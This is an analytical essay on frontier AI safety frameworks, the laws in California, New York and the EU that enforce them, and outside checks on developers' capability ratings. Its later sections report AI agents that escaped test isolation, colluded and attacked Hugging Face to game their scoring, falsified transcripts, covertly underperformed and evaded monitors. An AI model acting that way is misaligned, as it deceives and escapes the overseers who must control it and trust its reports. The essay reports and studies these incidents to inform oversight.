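OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, brings together the new rules and divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Each move to the next stage requires safety cases and a review. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. Two days earlier, the company had announced that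 four outside organisations would assess its work from inside.

These reviews make the tier somewhat less important. Under the 2025 framework, a model below Critical could go through most of its development without the special safeguards. If every frontier training run needs a safety case, OpenAI has less to gain by rating a model too low. The reviews are still OpenAI's own, and the company can change them, just as it can change the thresholds.

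The thresholds have stayed the same. The Critical cybersecurity wording that OpenAI applied to Astra in September 2026 matches the April 2025 text, except that it omits "tool-augmented" before "model". OpenAI kept the idea by explaining that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the framework by early December, so the existing text still requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified a standard for the safeguards, although it released such a model three months earlier.

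## Laws that hold companies to thresholds they write themselves

When OpenAI promised in April 2025 to halt development of Critical models, no American law obliged it to keep that promise. Since then, legislators have begun to make companies' own policies enforceable. California's Attorney General can now seek penalties from the largest developers if they break their published safety rules, and New York will be able to do so from January 2027. The EU takes a related approach through a code of practice. All three leave each company to write its own capability thresholds, and regulators then hold it to what it wrote.

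### California, New York and the EU code

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a frontier safety policy. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it defines thresholds for dangerous abilities and which safeguards it applies as a result.

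The law defines the harm those thresholds should prevent. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. But the law does not specify how capable a model must be before such a risk exists. A company can comply with a high or low threshold, as long as it applies the one it has published.

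With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any. A version of the bill analysed by the California State Assembly required yearly third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

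New York's RAISE Act went through similar cuts. The legislature's June 2025 version banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a legal limit that would have applied whatever the company's own policy said. The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, drops that ban. Davis Polk, a law firm, says it requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their own frameworks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version also omits third-party audits. Penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

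New York's law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use these powers to make loosely worded duties more specific, whereas California gave no agency comparable power. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

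The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in another way.

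The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This is more specific than California's requirement to describe an approach, but the company still chooses where each tier begins.

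The code is also the only one of the three that requires outside evaluation. Independent evaluators must test a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In use; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
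| Main size test | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Computing power and $500 million in revenue | 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Publication | Framework, and a report with each model | Framework, and reports on models | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk; full versions go to the AI Office |
| Capability thresholds | Company's own | Company's own | Company's own, for four named risks |
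| Outside evaluation | Company describes what it does | No audit requirement | Required, with two exceptions |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European fine is for breaking the AI Act, since the code itself is voluntary. It can also be much larger than SB 53's $1 million penalty. The smallest companies that SB 53 can penalize have $500 million in annual revenue, so they take in $1 million in less than 18 hours. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in annual revenue could be fined €600 million.

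California's legal penalty is too small to deter a company that cares only about money. If following its own policy would delay a release and cost the company $20 million, then S, in the first section's terms, is 20 times the maximum fine for one violation, and the company would save money by breaking the policy even if it were certain to be caught. A court could find several violations, and damage to the company's reputation might cost far more than the fine, but that reputational risk already existed when these policies were voluntary.

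### The same danger in different words

Companies that comply with these rules can define the same danger very differently. The table uses help with cyberattacks as an example because nearly every policy covers it. It compares what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to satisfy both California's law and the EU code.

| Company | Threshold or condition | Main evidence | Consequence |
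|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Hacking challenges, with an alert level below the threshold | Review of the risk and safeguards before release |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network | Threat scenarios, expert exercises and automated tests | Development stops |
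| OpenAI (Tier 2) | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Test scores and a "holistic judgment" | "Appropriate" safeguards |
| xAI | The model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted requests | Share of forbidden requests answered | Release may go ahead |

Suppose a model can break into an ordinary corporate network without help, but refuses 97% of requests to do so. OpenAI would place it in Tier 2, because refusals do not reduce the underlying ability. Google would have to estimate how much extra harm the model would cause. Meta's assessment would depend on whether the model uniquely enables the attack, which it does not if a rival's model can already carry it out. The model would meet xAI's condition, because it answers only 3% of forbidden requests.

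xAI's number is easy to check but says little about what the model could do once somebody gets past the refusals. A 3% answer rate is also less protective than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban a user who keeps trying, but the calculation shows why a low average may not stop a persistent attacker.

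xAI also tied one condition to a single benchmark. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, its August 2025 policy required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as true. Grok 4 scored 43%. In November 2025, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 49%, so it was less honest than its predecessor and still passed. The condition is the most precise of any described here, and also one of the weakest. It is hard to see why a model that lies in 49% of these tests should be acceptable and one that lies in 51% should not.

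Google's alert level is more like the margin of safety in the first section. It is a score set low enough that a model should reach it before the real threshold. When Google tested Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, enough to trigger the alert. It solved none of 13 harder challenges from start to finish, and Google concluded that it had not reached the threshold. Outsiders could tell from the alert that the model was close, which they could not have learned if Google had reported only that it was below the threshold. But Google also decides which further tests can overrule an alert, and it could in principle keep finding harder ones.

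### What comparative studies found

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, compares passages from 12 companies' policies. Most of the policies describe capability thresholds, protection against theft, safeguards for release, conditions for stopping, and ways to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. The study shows wide agreement on what a policy should discuss, but two companies can both have a threshold for cyberattacks without agreeing on anything else about it. The study does not grade the policies or test whether companies follow them.

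*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cited in the first section for its scores on risk tolerance, graded 12 company policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 policies would have scored 52%, so companies could correct much of the weakness by copying one another. However, the criteria reward detail in the published text, so a company with good internal practices but a brief policy would score badly.

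The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025. It also noted that there is little evidence on whether these policies reduce risk in practice.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has had two safety policies since it published the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the older one, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI designates the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so that is the policy California can most directly penalise the company for breaking.

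The newer document's top tier for cyberattacks, Tier 3, closely matches the Critical threshold in the older Preparedness Framework, but it omits the instruction to halt further development. It commits OpenAI only to withhold a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could therefore still try to use a broken promise in the Preparedness Framework, but would have to show that the promise misled somebody, and OpenAI could respond that it had made the promise reasonably and in good faith.

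Other passages are similarly cautious. OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts. It says it has treated models as above a threshold when it could not rule that out, but it does not set this as a standard for future decisions. It also adopts California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, but bases its weapons and cyberattack tiers on the Preparedness Framework, which covers only far larger harms.

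OpenAI removed harmful manipulation from its own policy in 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk because the EU code covers it. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for it, although the code requires measurable ones. The confidential version for the AI Office may include tiers, but readers of the public version cannot tell whether a model has reached one.

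### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against a High model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model combined High cybersecurity ability with the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. Its indirect tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. The company acknowledged that its wording was ambiguous, promised to clarify it, and said it was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous.

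OpenAI's reading is possible, since the policy mentions the two abilities together. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Its interpretation would have been final under a voluntary policy. SB 53 means a court could decide what the rule means, but only if the Attorney General sues, and no such case seems to have followed.

Three and a half months later, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which does not contain the disputed rule. In it, OpenAI promises safeguards suited to a model's abilities but does not list which ones a Tier 2 model needs. A complaint like the one in February would now be harder to bring, though OpenAI had other reasons to write a new document, including the EU code.

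The Midas Project made a simpler complaint in September, claiming that OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim depends much less on interpretation, because anyone can look for the assessments. The one for loss of control matters because a sign of Tier 2 in that category is that a model can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring, and Astra usually evaded one kind in OpenAI's sandbagging test. A single test does not place Astra in Tier 2, but it makes it more important for OpenAI to explain the model's tier.

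### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The first big court test of these promises relies mainly on older law. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. The caption does not cite SB 53, but that law could still matter because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to show that a business practice was unlawful.

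Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure, monitored environments, but that it ignored its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly disclosed only 27 cases. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the state was singling the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July.

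SB 53 fits this case poorly in some respects. It mostly requires companies to report incidents when someone dies or is hurt, or when the harm reaches the catastrophic level. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law.

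The duty to follow one's own framework looks more promising. Two months before the attack, OpenAI wrote in the Frontier Governance Framework that it runs models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning outgoing connections are normally limited, and that its environments are continuously monitored. Bonta could argue that the restrictions and monitoring were inadequate in July. OpenAI could answer that the restrictions existed and the agents got around them, and that "by default" allows for exceptions. A firm promise that no test model would reach the internet would have left much less room for dispute.

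The older law also offers remedies that SB 53 does not. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Each of the two defendants also faces penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total up to $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted one for each person OpenAI misled, as California courts have sometimes done, they could reach billions.

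Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties, but private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before the state sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

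### Why vague promises are safer

If the law punishes companies for breaking their own rules, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. A careful company that promises to have every new model tested by two outside laboratories is in violation the first time a laboratory drops out, while a careless one that says only that it "may seek outside advice" can hardly ever be. The careful company therefore takes on more legal risk, even if it does far more testing.

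SB 53 makes it fairly easy for a company to weaken its policy. The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, the law allows a company to relax a threshold, release a model under the new wording the next day and publish the change four weeks later. But the report it publishes with the model must still summarise how it assessed the risks, so it could be difficult to hide the change for that long without misleading readers.

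Raising the penalty would not necessarily help, because companies could weaken their policies to avoid it. Few large companies would rewrite a policy just to avoid a fine of $1 million per violation, but if the fine were $1 billion, their lawyers would probably suggest changing every "will" to "may". Higher penalties work better if the law also sets a minimum that companies cannot avoid by rewording their policies, such as the EU code's requirement for measurable tiers and independent evaluators.

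Supporters of these laws can reply that publication makes weak wording visible. Because companies had published their policies, researchers could grade 12 of them, and the Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its policy. A company that replaces a firm commitment with a soft one must publicly explain the change, and legislators can see which companies left a topic vague. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will also affect AI governance elsewhere, so a weakness exposed there could lead to better rules in other places.

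Publication alone has not yet produced strong policies. xAI, for example, published its lenient limit on dishonesty. Publication works when customers, investors or legislators react to what they read, but most of them lack the expertise to tell a demanding threshold from an easy one. New York's regulator can write rules from January, and could require companies to state each threshold precisely enough for an outsider to check whether a model has crossed it.

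## Outside checks on developers' ratings

California and New York let developers rate their own models without an outside test. Researchers, a British government institute and several private organisations have checked some of those ratings anyway, though their access has varied widely.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a higher tier for biology as a precaution in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had much evidence from real laboratories, because earlier hands-on studies were few and mostly very small or very short.

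In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI.

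Both groups worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, on tasks that together model how somebody might make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured the models' capabilities, not the companies' safeguards.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). In one of those tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but this gap was slightly too small to be statistically significant. AI users also tended to get further before they failed. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They added this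 analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The trial suggests that the companies' tests exaggerated the danger. METR (2025) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. But people who could consult o3 and competing models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than people with a search engine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model that can answer expert-level exam questions may be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or can't tell when an answer is wrong.

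But the trial was too small to prove over-classification. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Neither company's threshold specifies how much help is too much, but doubling the number of amateurs who can make a virus might well qualify. If a standard requires ruling out such an effect, a trial that merely fails to detect it is not enough. With these results in May 2025, Anthropic could probably have ruled out a fivefold increase in success but not a doubling.

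The participants also differed from the people the companies worry about. Both thresholds concern people with a basic technical background, whereas nobody in the trial had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Somebody with more training might ask better questions and catch more of the models' mistakes. But the trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out one project from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

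The trial was published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic rated Opus 4 and the same month it released Opus 4.6. A developer that waited for a trial like this before each release would fall far behind its competitors. The trial is modest evidence that the 2025 models belonged in a lower tier, but it does not show that the companies were wrong to choose the higher one given what they knew at the time.

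### Britain's hardest simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested OpenAI's Critical rating in cybersecurity more directly. It spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI deliberately left a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but that Zero Energy had none and followed many of the practices recommended to real companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

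| Model | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that could break into this network only three times out of four would manage that about 3% of the time.

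AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cybersecurity safeguards off, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do. Testing without safeguards is the right way to check a tier based on ability. However, the test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended.

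The lack of defenders may matter a good deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside company Irregular, gives the model a score of 52% on challenges that test evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. GPT-6 Astra was much better at breaking in, but apparently no better at avoiding detection.

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either attack many well-protected real systems or carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. Success on a single simulated network cannot show the first ability, and AISI's observations fit the second better. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

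GPT-5.6 Sol's failures also support OpenAI's decision to rate that model only High. AISI would have learned much less about where the line between the tiers should be from a test that every model passed. Every model may soon pass Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and a harder network could take months to build.

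So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models too. An outside test would be most valuable for a model that is close to a threshold but that its developer has rated below it, and AISI has not yet reported results for such a model. AISI finished its GPT-6.2 Astra runs on 13 November, before OpenAI launched the model, so it could have warned the company about a wrong rating. The public confirmation of GPT-6 Astra's rating came three months after OpenAI announced it.

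### A review of OpenAI's worst-case tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. If a company underestimates the risk of a model that runs only on its own servers, it can later add filters or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The rating for gpt-oss therefore had to hold even for a version that somebody had deliberately made more dangerous.

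OpenAI's researchers tried to produce such a version themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. This was much more demanding elicitation than giving the finished model a set of questions.

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method before it ran these experiments on the larger gpt-oss model. They saw an early draft, details of the training tasks and transcripts from a trial of the method on an older model. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or add tests, and were possible within 14 business days. METR made 17, including one suggestion about safeguards and three requests for information. METR's own count of what OpenAI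 adopted is as follows:

| Subject | Recommended | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

These add up to eight, but OpenAI counted nine. The difference may be a recommendation that METR considered only partly adopted. METR had asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for rating a model High, one of its six most urgent requests. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but would not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR could therefore help improve the test but could not check whether the result justified the rating.

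The review improved the evidence by reducing the risk of both underestimating and overestimating the models' abilities. OpenAI added training material that could bring out more of the model's ability in biology. It also fixed errors that had inflated scores on one test and reran all the models on it. That test mattered because it was the only one of the four on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

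There is no sign that the review changed the tier. OpenAI rates the ordinary version of gpt-oss below High in all three categories, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered version did not reach High either. The reviewers gave their advice before the final experiments, so OpenAI had not yet published a rating that they could overturn. METR's role also did not include deciding whether OpenAI should release the model. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account, and it removed a reference to the unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. METR says this did not affect its conclusions.

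OpenAI has since become more open about its criteria. In September 2026 it published GPT-6 Astra's biology scores with the indicative threshold for each test, so outsiders can at least see how far above or below each threshold the model scored.

### Why a test can miss an ability

Success on a well-designed test shows that a model can do a task, but failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. If each attempt is independent, ten attempts will all fail 60% of the time, and the testers may conclude that the model lacks the ability. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000.

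The software around the model also affects test results, because it determines which tools the model can use and how long it can keep working. In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI warns that a standard set-up is good for comparing systems but can understate what a model does with better software, citing GPT-5.5's results on cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator with a few days and a basic set-up is therefore more likely to miss an ability than the company that built the model is.

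The scoring rules can make an even larger difference. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can usually complete, measured by how long they take people. The technology news site eWEEK (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. If a tier began at 40 hours, for example, the model's rating would depend on how cheating was scored, which few readers would notice.

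Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, explains that some can use this knowledge to underperform on ability tests or appear safer than they are. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

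Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is compatible with AISI's figure because the two measure different things. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted those in which its analysis of the model's internal workings suggested that this awareness had shaped a real choice. But Anthropic said little about how those choices changed, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, but one that plays along with an obviously artificial scenario could look less safe than it is.

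For tiers based on ability, awareness of being tested matters only if the model then underperforms. AISI's 96% figure comes from tests of behaviour, not of skill in biology or hacking, and does not show that Mythos 5.2 underperformed. It still makes a low score harder to interpret, especially since GPT-6 Astra was able to underperform covertly when OpenAI told it to.

### Agents that studied their own scoring

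In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents were trying to get higher scores rather than lower ones. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated began to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they could not honestly complete.

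Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Outside reviewers often read transcripts to check whether a model earned its score, and falsifications make that check less reliable.

The incident had little direct bearing on Astra's tier, because Astra took no part. But it showed that testers can misread a result in either direction, since a high score may come from cheating, as it may have for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a failure may come from a broken task. Somebody has to read at least a sample of the records. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of that reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

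### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. It also doesn't cover what staff do with a model inside the company, or whether the company's monitors work. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by letting outsiders work on their premises.

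In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the nonprofit METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had workspace and company equipment. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors, whose work it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies had signed an accord with the White House in which developers promised to work with independent evaluators.

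| Assessor | Main task | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from Anthropic's models and research | Employee-like | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Check whether models try to subvert controls | Selected models, records and pre-approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions; claims based on staff conversations need its confirmation or independent evidence |
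| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models in training | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Selected records and versions of the model from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | As for METR, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

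OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Its staff have six weeks and can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether they can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. These are serious gaps because employees often know about problems that are not in any formal report. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

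In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Of the four assessors, Goodfire seems the least like an outside reviewer. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI says the first assessments by the four concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four is mainly responsible for checking whether a model belongs in High or Critical, but their findings could affect a rating indirectly. For example, a low biology score would be less reassuring if Apollo Research found that OpenAI's monitors often miss deliberate underperformance.

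### What METR's access to Anthropic revealed

METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to a check on a tier, because METR examined whether the pace of progress had doubled, which is the mark for the company's automated research threshold. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August 2026 had put AI's effect below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite and included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Only someone with access to the private version could have spotted the difference. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

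A larger METR team then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

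That range spans Anthropic's threshold, so even with unusual access, METR could not have settled the tier by measurement alone. The main estimate came from an index of benchmark scores, and the increase was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. The threshold itself is part of the problem, because benchmark scores can start rising twice as fast without research as a whole becoming twice as fast.

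Although Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking this judgement, METR had the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than leaving evidence out without saying so. But if two evaluators disagreed about the hidden evidence, the public could not tell which was right.

Access can still lead to corrections. METR criticised the argument about automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report and expected the company to change the public text. It then published a second version of its review to cover the changes. The correction affected the argument and not the conclusion, but readers need the argument to judge the next rating.

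### Independence and the right to publish

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 11-week assessment, or from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though both companies gave it free use of their models. METR estimated that its model use in the OpenAI investigation was worth about $400,000. Transluce is also working unpaid, with OpenAI covering the computing costs. These arrangements remove the most obvious incentive to please the company. Anthropic goes further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

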